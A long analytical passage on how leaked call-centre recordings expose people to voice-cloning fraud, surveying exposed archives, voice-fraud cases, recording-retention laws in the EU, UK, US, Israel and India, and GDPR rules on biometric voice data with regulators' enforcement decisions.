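Most of these cases involved contractors. MedHelp, the gyms, Edge and Filialcoop had all paid another firm to handle their calls. A contractor also tends to collect many clients' calls in one place. vpnMentor's *Marketing Company Fails to Secure Client Data and Exposes 1,000s to Fraud* describes CallX, whose software tracked telephone calls for marketing. CallX kept more than 114,000 files, mostly call recordings from various clients, in a single open store. People who called those clients had probably never heard of CallX.

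The companies that owned the calls had little chance of noticing the exposure. An open folder works normally for its intended users, and nothing alerts them when a stranger reads it. In every incident described here, an outsider reported the problem. European law makes both the controller and the processor responsible for security, but MedHelp, which had a right of inspection, did not find the fault through it.

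Strangers can find an open server within days. Broadvoice said it left its database open on 28 September 2020. Shodan listed it on 1 October, and Diachenko found it the same day. He and Fowler were both on the MacKeeper team that had found the VICI server, and Fowler later found Hello Gym's. The same few people keep finding these archives because they look for open storage.

That also means the published cases are a biased sample. Researchers search for unlocked folders and publish what they find. A thief who steals an archive with an employee's password has no reason to announce it, and a company that spots its own mistake may be able to deal with it quietly. There have probably been more break-ins than the one in the table, so fixing storage settings would prevent the leaks that have become public but not necessarily most of those that occur.

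The number of files in a leak can also overstate the number of useful voice samples. Only about 1,900 of Open V's 9,000 recordings were of any length, and the rest were mostly dropped calls. MacKeeper's copy of the VICI database took up 28 gigabytes, or about 71 kilobytes per recording. At the bit rate that Google Cloud uses, that is around 18 seconds, which is consistent with a telemarketer's cold calls. Many people hung up before leaving much of a sample, but the roughly 17,000 who gave their card details probably left plenty of speech.

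A single visitor can copy all of this. Over an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second, 28 gigabytes takes less than 40 minutes. The 170,000 hours of Swedish calls would come to about 2.4 terabytes at Google Cloud's bit rate and take a little over two days, if the storage unit could send the files that fast. Servers that stood open for two months or three years left ample time for this. MedHelp is the only company here that gave a count of downloads. Comparitech did not know whether anyone besides Diachenko had opened the Broadvoice data. Geffen and Cedras thought that many people and automated programs had probably found the Open V folder.

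Those who find leaked recordings handle them differently. Fowler takes a few screenshots and downloads nothing, while MacKeeper kept its copy of the VICI calls for several weeks and promised to delete it afterwards.

### Voices that leak from elsewhere

Companies also hold recorded speech for other reasons, and it leaks in the same way. In 2026 researchers from the news site Cybernews found an open Google storage folder belonging to Abceed, a Japanese app for learning English. Compare the Cloud's *Data leak and document security breach* reports that the folder held more than 46 million files, most of them recordings of users practising. Abceed, which reports five million users, closed the folder and made no public comment.

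Such recordings are probably better for cloning than telephone calls, because a learner speaks alone, close to the phone, and the sound never passes through a telephone line. The speech is in English, but a clone can speak a different language from its reference clip.

Call recordings are more useful to an impostor than recordings of practice sentences because they can also contain the speaker's personal details. Filialcoop's customers gave their names, addresses, national identity numbers and card details in their recorded calls. Minder pointed out that such calls link a caller's personal details to an account number and may include the answers to security questions.

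### Whether anyone has cloned a voice from a leaked call

None of the reports on these leaks describes a clone made from the recordings. Fowler discusses the danger at length but calls it hypothetical, and says there is no suggestion that anyone had misused the gym members' voices. The report gives three examples of real voice fraud but ties none of them to a leaked call. In 2019 criminals imitated a German chief executive and persuaded a British energy manager to transfer $243,000. In 2024 an employee in Hong Kong sent $25 million after seeing and hearing fake versions of company executives. In 2025 a woman in Florida paid $15,000 to criminals who had cloned her daughter's voice from videos on social media.

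Public audio was the easier source in the Florida case, and it will be for many victims. A criminal targeting a particular family can search for the daughter by name, download a clean recording in a minute, and learn from the same page who her mother is. To use a call archive instead, the criminal would have to find an open one and hope the daughter was in it. Executives of large companies give interviews and speak at conferences, so criminals can clone their voices without a leaked call.

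Criminals often do not need to clone a voice. Forrester's *Inside The Odido Breach* cites press reports that attackers talked a call-centre employee at the Dutch telecoms operator Odido into approving a fraudulent login request. They then took data on 6.2 million current and former customers, including passport and bank account numbers, and published it when Odido refused to pay. Much fraud against customers does not need a clone either. An impostor of roughly the right age who knows the account number may be as convincing as a clone to a bank employee who has never heard the customer.

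The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A victim who hears a familiar voice on the telephone can't tell which recording it was cloned from. The police could trace a clone to an archive only if they found the criminal's files, and the companies that leaked the recordings mostly don't know who copied them. Several of the largest leaks also happened before VALL-E appeared in 2023. Anyone who copied the Filialcoop or Bank of Cardiff calls in 2019 would have had little use for the voices then, but any copies they kept could be used for cloning now.

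The argument that cloners can already use public audio also fails for people who have none, which may include many of the pensioners who borrowed from Filialcoop and the patients who called 1177 at night. Their voices were in an archive because they needed a loan or a nurse. The children Verdict heard in the background of a holiday booking call had even less choice.

An archive also makes a different kind of fraud possible. Someone cloning voices from social media has to find a suitable recording of each victim and then work out their telephone number and bank, but a leaked archive supplies much of this. A program could go through the 57,000 Swedish files with telephone numbers in their names, cut out a few seconds of each caller and store the clip under the number, without anyone listening to the calls. Extracting the other information in the calls used to be slow, which is why The Parallax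 noted that recordings are harder to go through than a stolen database. Speech recognition has removed most of that difficulty, and 9,000 of the Teletext Holidays calls did not need it, because their transcripts were stored with the audio.

A clone of a customer's voice is most useful to a thief where a system or person checks the voice, such as a bank's voice login, or a relative or long-standing adviser who would notice a stranger. Elsewhere, what the customer said in the recording is the greater danger, and a thief can use it without any software.

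Call archives particularly expose agents, who speak in every call they take and so leave far more of their voice in the archive than any one customer does. Geffen and Cedras thought that criminals might use the Open V files to pose as staff of Edge or of an insurer and persuade clients to redirect their payments. The folder held both the voices of brokers, which long-standing clients would know, and the policy details that those clients would expect their broker to know.

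## Which recordings the law requires to be kept, and for how long

A company can leave less for a thief to copy by deleting the recordings it has no legal duty to keep. Some laws require a company to record certain calls and keep the recordings. Others don't require it to record, but do require it to keep any recording it makes. Many laws only require a record of what the parties agreed, which can be an email or a written note.

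### Duties to record calls and keep the audio

Article 16(7) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires investment firms to record telephone conversations about clients' orders and about trades on the firm's own account, including trades that never happen. The earlier version of the law let each member state decide whether to require recording, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2016), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, gives the retention period as five years, or up to seven if the national regulator asks, for example during a complicated investigation.

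The UK kept this duty after leaving the EU. *SYSC 10A Recording telephone conversations and electronic communications*, a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, applies to firms that arrange deals in financial instruments such as shares, trade in them, or manage investments. A firm must take all reasonable steps to record relevant calls on any phone that it provides or lets its staff use. It must also try to stop staff from making such calls on private phones that it cannot record. Clients can ask for a copy of their recordings, so an impostor could also obtain a reference clip by convincing the firm that they are the client.

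The British period is also five years, or up to seven if the FCA requests it. But since 23 October 2025, firms have had to tell clients that a recording will be available to the client for five years and to the FCA for seven. A firm that has told clients this would probably hesitate to delete a recording after five years, even without an FCA request, so seven years may become the usual period.

American futures brokers have to keep recordings for a much shorter time. In 2012 the CFTC, the US regulator of futures and other commodity derivatives, required brokers to record the quotes, instructions and other conversation that lead to a trade. The rule covers brokers that hold customers' accounts, brokers that pass on orders and earned more than $5 million from doing so over the previous three years, and certain members of exchanges. *§ 1.31 Regulatory records; retention and production* (eCFR)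 requires them to keep the recordings for at least one year, although they must keep most other records for five.

The American rule covers only calls that lead to a trade, while MiFID II also covers calls that were intended to lead to one but didn't. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because nobody knows at the start of a call whether it will lead to a trade. A broker that wants to comply has to record every call that might lead to one and can only sort them afterwards.

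Most American stockbrokers have no general duty to record calls. *3170. Tape Recording of Registered Persons by Certain Firms*, a rule from the industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, applies only to firms that have hired many people from brokers expelled from the industry for sales abuses. A firm with five to nine registered staff falls under the rule if at least 40% of them worked for such a broker in the last three years. With 10 to 19 staff the threshold is four people, and with 20 or more it is 20%. The firm must then record every call between its registered staff and existing or potential customers, and keep the recordings for at least three years. A firm that crosses the threshold for the first time can avoid the duty by cutting staff within 30 days.

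FINRA also requires these firms to catalogue the recordings by employee and date. This lets a supervisor find one broker's calls, and it would let a thief find hours of that broker's speech just as easily.

The duty to record is broader for Medicare, the American health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Private insurers sell Medicare plans through agents, brokers and other marketing firms. The CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires these firms to record all marketing, sales and enrolment calls in full, including the audio of web calls. They don't have to record other calls. A rule published in April 2026 cut the time they must keep the recordings from ten years to six, and Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026) gives 1 October as the start date for the rule's marketing changes. Enrolment records must still be kept for ten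 years, and when someone joins a plan by telephone, the enrolment part of the call serves as that record.

A new Israeli law requires certain businesses to record telephone sales of 750 shekels or more and gives the customer a right to the recording, Nevo Shafir (2026) reported in *כלי לצרכנים, נטל לעסקים*. Supporters expect fewer disputes, while opponents expect more lawsuits from habitual claimants and costs that businesses will pass on to customers. Businesses will have to keep the recordings for up to two years, according to Nitzan Shafir (2026) in *הצד הפחות מוכר של חוק ההקלטות*.

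### Duties that begin only when a company records

*§ 1006.100 Record retention*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation F, does not require American debt collectors to record telephone calls. If a collector does record calls about a debt, it must keep each recording for three years from the date of the call.

Debt collectors must keep every collection call they record, including those recorded only to train staff, because a recording can show whether the collector obeyed the law. If collectors could choose which recordings to keep, they could delete the ones in which an employee threatened somebody. A collector cannot record every call and delete most of them after a month, so if it wants to hold fewer voices, it has to record fewer calls.

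The three-year period starts later for other records. A collector must keep its call logs and letters until three years after its last activity on the debt. If it pursues the debt for a decade, it must keep them long after the law stops requiring it to keep recordings of the early calls.

### Records that need not be audio

SYSC 10A lets some British firms, such as small financial advisers, write a note of a conversation instead of recording it. This applies to firms that are not subject to MiFID's full requirements and that serve solely or mainly retail clients. The note must give the date and time, the people taking part, who started the conversation, and the details of the order, such as its price and volume.

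India's securities regulator, SEBI, moved in the same direction on 23 October 2026. Prokerala's *SEBI relaxes call recording requirement for research analysts' institutional investor interactions* (2026) reports that research analysts no longer have to keep recordings of their conversations with institutional investors. They must still keep a record of their dealings with clients for five years, but signed documents, text messages and emails from a registered address are enough. Free Press Journal's *SEBI Eases Rules For Research Analysts* (2026) adds that the change took effect on 8 November, and that analysts must keep the records longer while a dispute remains unresolved.

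The US rule on telephone sales mostly requires companies to keep data about calls. The Federal Trade Commission's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024), which amended the rule, requires sellers and telemarketers to keep details such as the number called, the time and length of the call, and the product offered. It also raised the retention period from two years to five. It did not require companies to record every sales call, but even before the amendment they had to record some transactions in full, such as a free trial that turns into a paid subscription when the seller already has the customer's account details.

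The FTC now requires a company that relies on spoken consent to keep a recording of both the request and the reply, clear enough to show what the customer agreed to. Its 2022 proposal would have accepted the telemarketer's script as a record of the request. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objected that telemarketers often depart from their scripts, and that a company could produce recorded yeses without any context. The FTC agreed and required audio of the request too.

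A recording limited to that exchange may hold only a second or two of the customer's voice, less than the three seconds that VALL-E needed. Companies can still keep the whole call, and the FTC assumed that most already recorded both sides of the exchange in the ordinary course of business.

| Rule | Who must comply | Calls | How long | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, Article 16(7) (EU) | Investment firms | Client orders and own trades, including trades that fall through | 5 years, up to 7 on request | Audio |
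| SYSC 10A (UK) | Investment firms and fund managers | Similar, plus investment management | 5 years, up to 7 on request | Audio, or a note for some retail firms |
| CFTC 1.35 and 1.31 (US) | Larger futures brokers, some exchange members | Those leading to a trade | At least 1 year | Audio |
| FINRA 3170 (US) | Brokers with many staff from expelled firms | All calls between registered staff and customers | At least 3 years | Audio |
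| Medicare marketing rules (US) | Firms marketing Medicare plans | Marketing, sales and enrolment | 6 years, 10 for enrolment | Audio for 3 years, then audio or transcript for sales calls |
| Israel's 2026 law | Certain businesses | Sales of 750 shekels or more | Up to 2 years | Audio |
| Regulation F (US) | Debt collectors | Any collection call they record | 3 years | Audio |
| Telemarketing Sales Rule (US) | Sellers and telemarketers | Those with spoken consent | 5 years | Audio of the request and reply |
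| SEBI's analyst rules (India) | Research analysts | Discussions with clients about their services | 5 years | Any legally verifiable record |

### Why regulators want the sound

According to Hogan Lovells, the EU requires recording to settle disputes between a firm and its client over the terms of a deal, help supervisors check how staff treat customers, and deter or expose market abuse. The CFTC likewise wanted to preserve evidence for its investigations. FINRA is concerned about mis-selling, because people who leave an expelled broker may take its sales methods with them.

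A written note is weaker evidence on all these points because the firm writes it. An employee who misled a customer is unlikely to include the misleading sentence, and one who misheard an order will write down the wrong order. EPIC objects to scripts for the same reason, since a script records what the telemarketer was supposed to say.

Recordings can also protect customers. *CCTS Asks CRTC for Clearer Telecom Complaint Records* (Blake, 2026) reports that the Canadian body that handles telecoms complaints says missing call recordings and chat logs make disputed charges harder to resolve. It has asked the country's telecoms regulator to clarify the rules. Keeping recordings for less time to reduce the risk of cloning could leave customers unable to prove that an agent promised them a lower price.

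The need for audio declines with time, however. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that CMS officials justified the shorter retention period for Medicare calls by saying that long retention is a burden and that very old calls are unlikely to help investigators with current problems. The CFTC set a one-year period for much the same kind of call that European firms keep for five years. US and European regulators both want evidence of market abuse, so at least one of these periods probably reflects custom or caution more than any measurement of when investigators stop needing the recordings.

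### Where a transcript is enough

The new Medicare rule gives the clearest permission to replace audio with text. According to Word & Brown's *NABIP Secures Major Wins for Agents and Beneficiaries*, a firm must keep the audio for the first three years and may keep either the audio or a complete transcript for the next three. For a sales call on 2 November 2026 in which nobody enrols, the old rule would have required the firm to keep the recording of the customer's voice until November 2036. Under the new rule, the firm can delete the audio in November 2029 and keep only the transcript until November 2032.

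This removes the voice at the halfway point but leaves what the customer said, including any illnesses and medicines they mentioned. The firm also has to check that the software caught every word before deleting the audio, because it can't correct the transcript afterward. Crowell & Moring describe a similar concession for prescription drug plans, which may document their drug coverage decisions with transcripts or call notes instead of audio.

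The other audio rules do not let a company keep a transcript instead of the recording. SYSC 10A requires firms to store telephone recordings in a format that people can replay or copy, and to ensure their quality, accuracy and completeness. FINRA's definition allows any electronic or digital recording, but not text. Regulation F requires debt collectors to keep "the recording". A company bound by these rules can make transcripts for staff to work from, but it must also store the audio.

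Under the British wording, the firm must keep the original in a format in which nobody can alter or delete it. The firm therefore seems unable to replace it with a version in which software has disguised the speaker's voice or added protective noise. It could make such a version for everyday use, but the clean recording would remain in the archive.

### What keeps recordings longer than the rule

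Nearly all these periods are minimums. FINRA requires retention for "not less than three years", and the CFPB notes that nothing in its rule stops a debt collector from keeping records longer. Such a rule stops a company from deleting a recording early but never requires the company to delete it. Limits on how long a company may keep recordings come from other laws, such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which forbids companies to keep personal data longer than the purpose for holding it requires.

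Companies may want to keep recordings for longer than the law requires. In England, a customer usually has six years to sue over a breach of contract, a year more than the ordinary period under SYSC 10A. A bank that deleted the recording of a disputed order after five years might face a claim in the sixth without its best evidence. The law does not require the bank to keep the call for that extra year, so the bank has to judge how often such claims arise and how much they cost. Claims over balance enquiries probably almost never arise.

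When a company faces or expects a lawsuit or an official investigation, a litigation hold requires it to keep the relevant records even after their normal retention period ends. Ideally, the hold affects only a few calls with one customer, but a company that cannot search its archive by customer or subject may be unable to pick them out. The simplest response is then to stop all deletion until the case ends.

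The FTC's longer period for telemarketing records is partly a response to companies that ignore such holds. EPIC told the commission that Vermont's attorney general had asked TCA VoIP, a telecoms provider, to preserve its call records during an investigation, and had accused it of deliberately letting them lapse. EPIC argued that bad actors destroy records as soon as they can. But a company willing to defy an attorney general's request may well defy a five-year rule too, while honest companies will obey the rule and store more data about their customers.

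Storage that nobody can erase adds to the problem. The British ban on altering or deleting the original follows Article 76 of the EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565*. In the United States, FINRA members must store the records required by its rules in a format that satisfies SEC Rule 17a-4. Firms can meet such requirements with a lock that prevents a file from being deleted before a set date. If an administrator sets the lock to seven years for the whole archive, the company cannot delete even the recordings it never had to keep, and a thief can still copy them.

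The rules also make archives easier to search. Since the CFTC amended its rule in 2015, brokers have had to store records so that staff can find any particular one promptly, according to the CFTC's *Records of Commodity Interest and Related Cash or Forward Transactions*. But the rule clearly helps security in one way, by requiring brokers to keep an up-to-date inventory of every system that holds the information needed to find or produce their electronic records. With a similar list, MedHelp might have known that its patients' calls were on a contractor's storage unit.

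### One bank's calls

Suppose a British bank offers share dealing, loans and current accounts, and answers a million calls a year. It records them all, and one setting keeps every recording for five years, because that is what the rule for share dealing requires. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Subject of the call | Calls a year | Rule that requires the recording | Recordings held after five years |
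|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for shares and funds | 50,000 | SYSC 10A | 250,000 |
| Loans and late payments | 150,000 | None of those above | 750,000 |
| Balances, lost cards, passwords | 800,000 | None of those above | 4,000,000 |

The bank ends up with five million recordings, of which SYSC 10A requires 250,000, or 5%. The other 4.75 million include the voices of customers who have never bought a share and called only about a lost card. If the bank kept recordings for seven years to be safe, it would hold seven million, and the rule would still require 5% of them.

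Some calls are hard to classify. A customer may order shares and then ask about an overdraft in the same call. Since the firm may not alter the original recording, it has to keep the overdraft conversation along with the order. For other calls, it may be unclear whether the rule applies, such as when an adviser describes several investments but the customer cannot trade during the conversation. The question in ESMA's *Scope of the record keeping obligation of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2025) concerned such calls. A bank that wants to avoid a dispute with its regulator will record them.

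These cases justify keeping somewhat more than 5% of recordings, but not all of them. The bank already knows which number the customer rang or which menu option they chose, so it could give the share-dealing line its own retention period. It would also need a way for staff to mark calls in which a customer gives an order on the wrong line, such as the lost-card line.

An American bank with the same business would have to keep even fewer recordings. Its stockbroking arm would have no duty under FINRA's rule unless it had hired heavily from expelled firms, and its futures arm would have to keep order calls for one year. Regulation F would not normally apply when the bank collected its own overdue loans, because the underlying law mainly covers people who collect debts for others. If the bank hired an agency to collect them, the agency would have to keep any recordings it made for three years.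 None of these rules covers calls in which a customer asks for a balance.

### Whether rule-makers have considered cloning

Most of these duties are older than zero-shot voice cloning. The first version of FINRA's rule took effect in 1998, the CFTC's duty dates from 2012 and MiFID II from 2014, so the people who drafted them could hardly have considered the risk of cloning.

The same excuse does not apply to the decisions since 2024, but none of them seems to have weighed the risk of voice cloning either. The arguments over Medicare calls come closest. Word & Brown, reporting on a campaign by an association of insurance agents, lists lower data security risk and lower storage costs among the benefits of the shorter retention period. ThinkAdvisor's account of CMS's reasons does not mention security. Nitzan Shafir reports that opponents of Israel's law warned the privacy regulator could fine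 businesses over the recordings they must now make. That concern is more about the businesses' liability than the customers' voices.

When the FTC explained the amended rule in 2024, it discussed voice cloning as something that telemarketers do. A sales message played in a cloned voice counts as a prerecorded message, and the telemarketer must keep records of the firm that supplies the cloning. The World Privacy Forum, another campaign group, asked the commission to make call centres record their use of voice recognition and emotion analysis. The FTC replied that it lacked the evidence to require this or to restrict the technology, but would continue to monitor it.

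Campaigners also wanted privacy protections for the new records. In response, the FTC banned companies from selling or reusing any list they compile to comply with the rule, and reminded them of their general duty to take reasonable care of customers' data. The ban concerns lists of consumers, and the commission did not discuss in its explanation what someone could do with a stolen recording of a customer giving consent.

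## When a recording counts as biometric data under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a recorded customer call is personal data because the company can tell whose call it is. It becomes specially protected biometric data only when someone uses software to identify the speaker by voice. A thief who copies the archive gets the same audio whether or not this processing has taken place.

### The test

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9(1) treats biometric data as a special category, like data about health, religion and sexual orientation, but only when the purpose of the processing is to identify a person uniquely. Companies may process special category data only if an exception in Article 9(2) applies. For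 a call centre that wants to recognise callers by voice, the usual exception is the caller's explicit consent.

Under Recital 51, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a photograph of a person counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by specific technical means that allow the person to be identified or authenticated. The recital does not mention voices, but a call recording is comparable to the photograph, and a speaker embedding is comparable to the measurements that face recognition software takes.

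Whether data are biometric under Article 4(14) depends on what they make possible, while the prohibition in Article 9(1) depends on why somebody processes them. Software can therefore produce biometric data without triggering the prohibition. The table applies both articles to a caller's voice. Its answers on emotion and cloning are based on the articles' wording and are open to argument.

| What a company does with the call | Biometric data under Article 4(14)? | Prohibited by Article 9(1) without an exception? |
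|---|---|---|
| Stores the recording | Disputed | No |
| Scores the caller's emotions | Probably not | Probably not |
| Computes an embedding to check who is calling | Yes | Yes |
| Computes an embedding to clone the voice | Probably | Probably not, since the purpose is imitation |

The first row is disputed because regulators use the term "biometric data" differently. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national regulators agree on common guidance, applied the GDPR to speech in its Guidelines 02/2021 on voice assistants. According to Gastine Menou's *EU EDPB launches public consultation on virtual voice assistants guidelines*, the draft guidelines describe voice data as biometric data in general. The ICO uses the term more narrowly, as its example of the recorded meeting showed. The difference has little effect on Article 9, which depends on the purpose of the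 processing under either reading, but it could matter in a contract that forbids a supplier to hold "biometric data" without defining the term.

The EDPB and the ICO agree about voice recognition. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board issues draft guidance on virtual voice assistants* explains that using a voiceprint to identify somebody is special category processing and ordinarily needs freely given consent. The provider must offer an equivalent service to people who refuse, and should keep the voiceprint on the user's device instead of a remote server. A bank could offer an equivalent service by letting callers answer security questions, but keeping voiceprints on callers' devices is hard over the telephone because a landline cannot store them.

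### HMRC's seven million voiceprints

The UK tax authority, HMRC, introduced Voice ID in January 2017 to speed up security checks on some of its helplines. Callers repeated a set phrase, and their voice served as their password. HMRC had collected data from about seven million people in this way by October 2018, according to DWF's *The ICO takes Enforcement Action against HMRC* (2019).

HMRC needed callers' explicit consent because its service used the characteristics of their voices to recognise them. Wired-Gov's *Using biometric data in a fair, transparent and accountable manner*, a copy of the ICO's blog post, explains that HMRC had not told callers they could decline or given them a clear way to do so. After a complaint from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the ICO concluded that HMRC appeared to have given "little or no consideration" to data protection principles when it introduced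 the service.

On 9 May 2019 the ICO ordered HMRC to delete, within 28 days, all Voice ID data from people who had not given explicit consent. DWF notes that HMRC also had to make its suppliers delete their copies. Decision Marketing's *HMRC forced to delete 5m voice IDs in GDPR breach* reports that HMRC planned to delete nearly five million voiceprints and keep about 1.5 million that were in use.

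An order like this does not cover ordinary recordings of the same people discussing their tax bills, because the ICO does not count those as biometric data. Recomputing voiceprints from those recordings without consent would break the law again, but the law would not deter a thief who took the recordings.

### The case for the line

If a bank stores a call on Monday and computes a speaker embedding from it on Tuesday to recognise the customer in future, the stricter rules of Article 9 apply from Tuesday.

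Recognition software that computes an embedding for each call lets the bank find every call that one person made, including those from a withheld number or about somebody else's account. Someone who rang anonymously to report a fraud would no longer be anonymous. Without the software, one employee would need more than 40 working years to listen to a million five-minute calls. A company can also easily tell when its recordings start to count as biometric data, because it has to obtain the software and decide to use it.

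Without the line between ordinary recordings and biometric data, Article 9 would cover every voicemail and recorded meeting. Companies would need explicit consent or another exception for each recording, and customers could refuse consent. Investment firms could not accept a refusal, since MiFID II obliges them to record client orders. Lawmakers would have to write an exception for each retention mandate, and a prohibition with that many exceptions would offer callers little protection.

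### The case against it

A leak of a bank's call archive can be just as dangerous when the archive contains no biometric data under the GDPR. A thief who steals only the recordings already has a reference clip of the customer. If the bank has also computed voiceprints, which can count as biometric data, the thief gains only a list of numbers that anyone could have computed from the clip.

A voiceprint may be less useful to an impostor than a recording, even though the GDPR protects it more strongly. It is a list of numbers, called an embedding, that works only with models built around the network that produced it. Most cloning models therefore could not use a bank's voiceprint, but any of them can use a recording.

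Lawmakers adopted the GDPR in 2016, about two years before researchers used speaker embeddings to copy a voice from seconds of speech. Its test for biometric data, which is based on recognition, covered the main technical threat to a recorded voice at the time. Now that anyone can download cloning software, the company's intended use of a recording is a poor guide to how others might use it.

Speech scientists have also questioned the idea of a template that identifies a speaker. ISCA SIG-SPSC's *Comments to the EDPB Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants* explains that recognition systems use probabilistic models of how a speaker's voice typically varies. A match is therefore a matter of degree, and the phrase "unique identification" suggests more certainty than the software provides. This is a weaker objection to drawing the line by purpose, because a company that tries to recognise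 callers has the purpose that Article 9 describes even if its software sometimes misidentifies them.

The line makes sense as a limit on recognising people, but a company should not use it to decide how well to protect its archive. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, whatever category the data belong to, so a company can count cloning among the risks of an ordinary recording. Some recordings also fall under Article 9 because of what callers say. When people described their symptoms to the Swedish health line 1177, they gave it health data, which would be special category data even in a transcript.

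### The rules for every recording

Every call recording needs a legal basis under Article 6, whether or not it counts as biometric data. Companies usually rely on a legal duty to record, the caller's consent, or their own legitimate interests, which they must weigh against the caller's interests. Consent requires a clear action by the caller, so a company using the Google Cloud menu setting that records callers who press nothing would struggle to show that those callers had consented.

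Article 5 also sets principles for handling recordings. Purpose limitation means that a company must specify why it records and may not later use the recordings in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. Minimisation limits it to the data it needs, which can mean recording only some calls or parts of calls. Under storage limitation, it must delete the recordings or make them anonymous once it no longer needs them. It must also keep them secure, which MedHelp and Voice Integrate failed to do in the 1177 case.

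A company can keep each kind of call for a different purpose, and so have a different deadline for deleting it. Fox Rothschild's *EDPB issues draft guidelines on data protection aspects of voice assistants* (2021) describes the EDPB's advice on retention as granular and specific to each purpose. Under that advice, the British bank in the previous section would have to explain why it keeps calls reporting lost cards for as long as calls placing share orders.

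### What a retention mandate changes

When a law requires a company to record calls or keep recordings, Article 6(1)(c) is the legal basis, and the company doesn't need the caller's consent. Callers also have no right to object, because that right applies to processing based on legitimate interests or a public task.

People can ordinarily ask a company to erase their data, for example when it no longer needs the data or when they withdraw their consent. Article 17(3)(b) removes that right to the extent that the company needs the data to comply with a legal obligation. The UK's version of the GDPR has the same provisions. Suppose a customer asks the same British bank to delete two call recordings, one of a share order and one of a lost-card report. The bank must keep the share order until its five years are up, or seven if the regulator asks. It has no such duty for the lost-card call, so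 it would need another reason to keep that recording.

The words "to the extent" limit the exception to keeping the recording for the mandated period. A bank that stores calls for its regulator therefore cannot rely on the mandate to analyse the same calls for marketing. The obligation must also come from EU law or the law of a member state. A Frankfurt firm that also has to obey an American recording rule cannot rely on that rule under Article 6(1)(c) and would have to argue legitimate interests instead.

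Under a mandate, the customer therefore has no say in whether the company may hold their voice, but the company remains fully responsible for keeping the recording secure.

### Cosmospace: recording every call

The French company Cosmospace, which sells clairvoyance by telephone, recorded every call between its clairvoyants, customers and switchboard operators. The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, inspected the company in 2021 and fined it €250,000 on 26 September 2024 (CNIL, *Online clairvoyance*, 2024). It also fined Telemaque, which offers clairvoyance by chat and text message, €150,000.

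Cosmospace gave four reasons for recording. It wanted to check quality and train staff, prove that customers had taken out a contract and that it had performed it, answer legal requests, and protect people whose lives were in danger. The CNIL did not reject these aims, but found that none of them justified recording every call in full, and set out what would have been enough:

| Cosmospace's reason | What the CNIL would have accepted |
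|---|---|
| Quality checks and training | A sample of conversations |
| Proof of the contract | The part of an operator's call that clearly concerns the conclusion of the contract |
| Protecting people in distress | An employee starts the recording by hand |

Most companies that record by choice give the first two reasons, so the reasoning should be relevant well beyond clairvoyance services. It also carries some weight outside France. The EDPB's *The French SA fines COSMOSPACE EUR 250,000 and TELEMAQUE EUR 150,000* lists regulators in 16 other countries as concerned in the Cosmospace case, and the CNIL adopted both fines in cooperation with its European counterparts.

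The CNIL's limits would have done more to protect what customers told a clairvoyant than to protect their voices. If the contract part of a call lasts two minutes and the customer speaks for 40% of it, the recording holds 48 seconds of the customer's voice, 16 times the length of VALL-E's three-second clip. Cosmospace would still have had a usable reference clip of nearly everyone who bought by telephone, but not of people who called without buying, unless their calls were in the sample.

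The CNIL also found that both companies had kept data too long. Cosmospace kept customers' data for six years after the relationship ended so that it could send them advertising, though the CNIL recommends a limit of three years for that purpose. Telemaque kept six years of data in its active database without sorting them or restricting access. The CNIL accepted that a company may need some customer data for possible lawsuits, but said it must pick out those data and move them to an archive that fewer people can open.

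Both companies also broke Article 9 by processing what customers said about their health, religious beliefs and sex lives without explicit consent. The CNIL held that a customer does not give explicit consent merely by wanting a consultation and volunteering the details. The size of the fines reflects all these breaches, including unlawful advertising, and a shared database on more than 1.5 million people, so nobody can tell how much of Cosmospace's fine was for recording too many calls.

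### Budapest Bank: scoring every caller's emotions

Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls, and software analysed the new recordings every night. According to the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the software searched for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose whom to call back from this ranking. The system stored the results with the recordings for 45 days.

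The bank did not tell callers about this analysis. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* notes that the bank's privacy notice mentioned only quality assurance and complaint prevention. Customers also could not object, because the system could not exclude anyone, and the bank knew this when it planned the analysis.

The bank relied on its legitimate interest in keeping customers and working more efficiently. Hungary's data protection authority, the NAIH, found that the bank had not properly weighed that interest against the interests of its customers. The bank's own risk assessment rated the analysis as high risk but included no real measures to reduce the risk. On 8 February 2022 the NAIH fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the other processing only if it was brought into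 line with the GDPR.

The decision lists breaches of seven articles, including those on legal basis, purpose limitation, transparency and the right to object, but not Article 9. The software examined the sound of every caller's voice far more closely than an employee would, but it did so to estimate mood, and the bank already knew from its records who was calling. Intensive voice analysis of an archive can therefore fall outside the special protection for biometric data, though the bank still received a large fine under the ordinary rules.

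According to CMS, the NAIH did not hold that using AI to analyse customer calls was unlawful in itself, but hinted that only informed and freely given consent could justify this kind of analysis. That would be inconvenient for banks, because many angry callers would presumably refuse consent.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The GDPR's current definitions still apply, because the EU has not yet adopted the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission proposed this package of amendments to the GDPR and other EU laws on data and online privacy in November 2025. The Council of the EU announced its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament cannot start until the Parliament has its own position. Rudl expected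 one in February 2027, but in December *Digital Omnibus*, a report by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, described the Parliament's talks as paused because of divisions in its largest group, the EPP.

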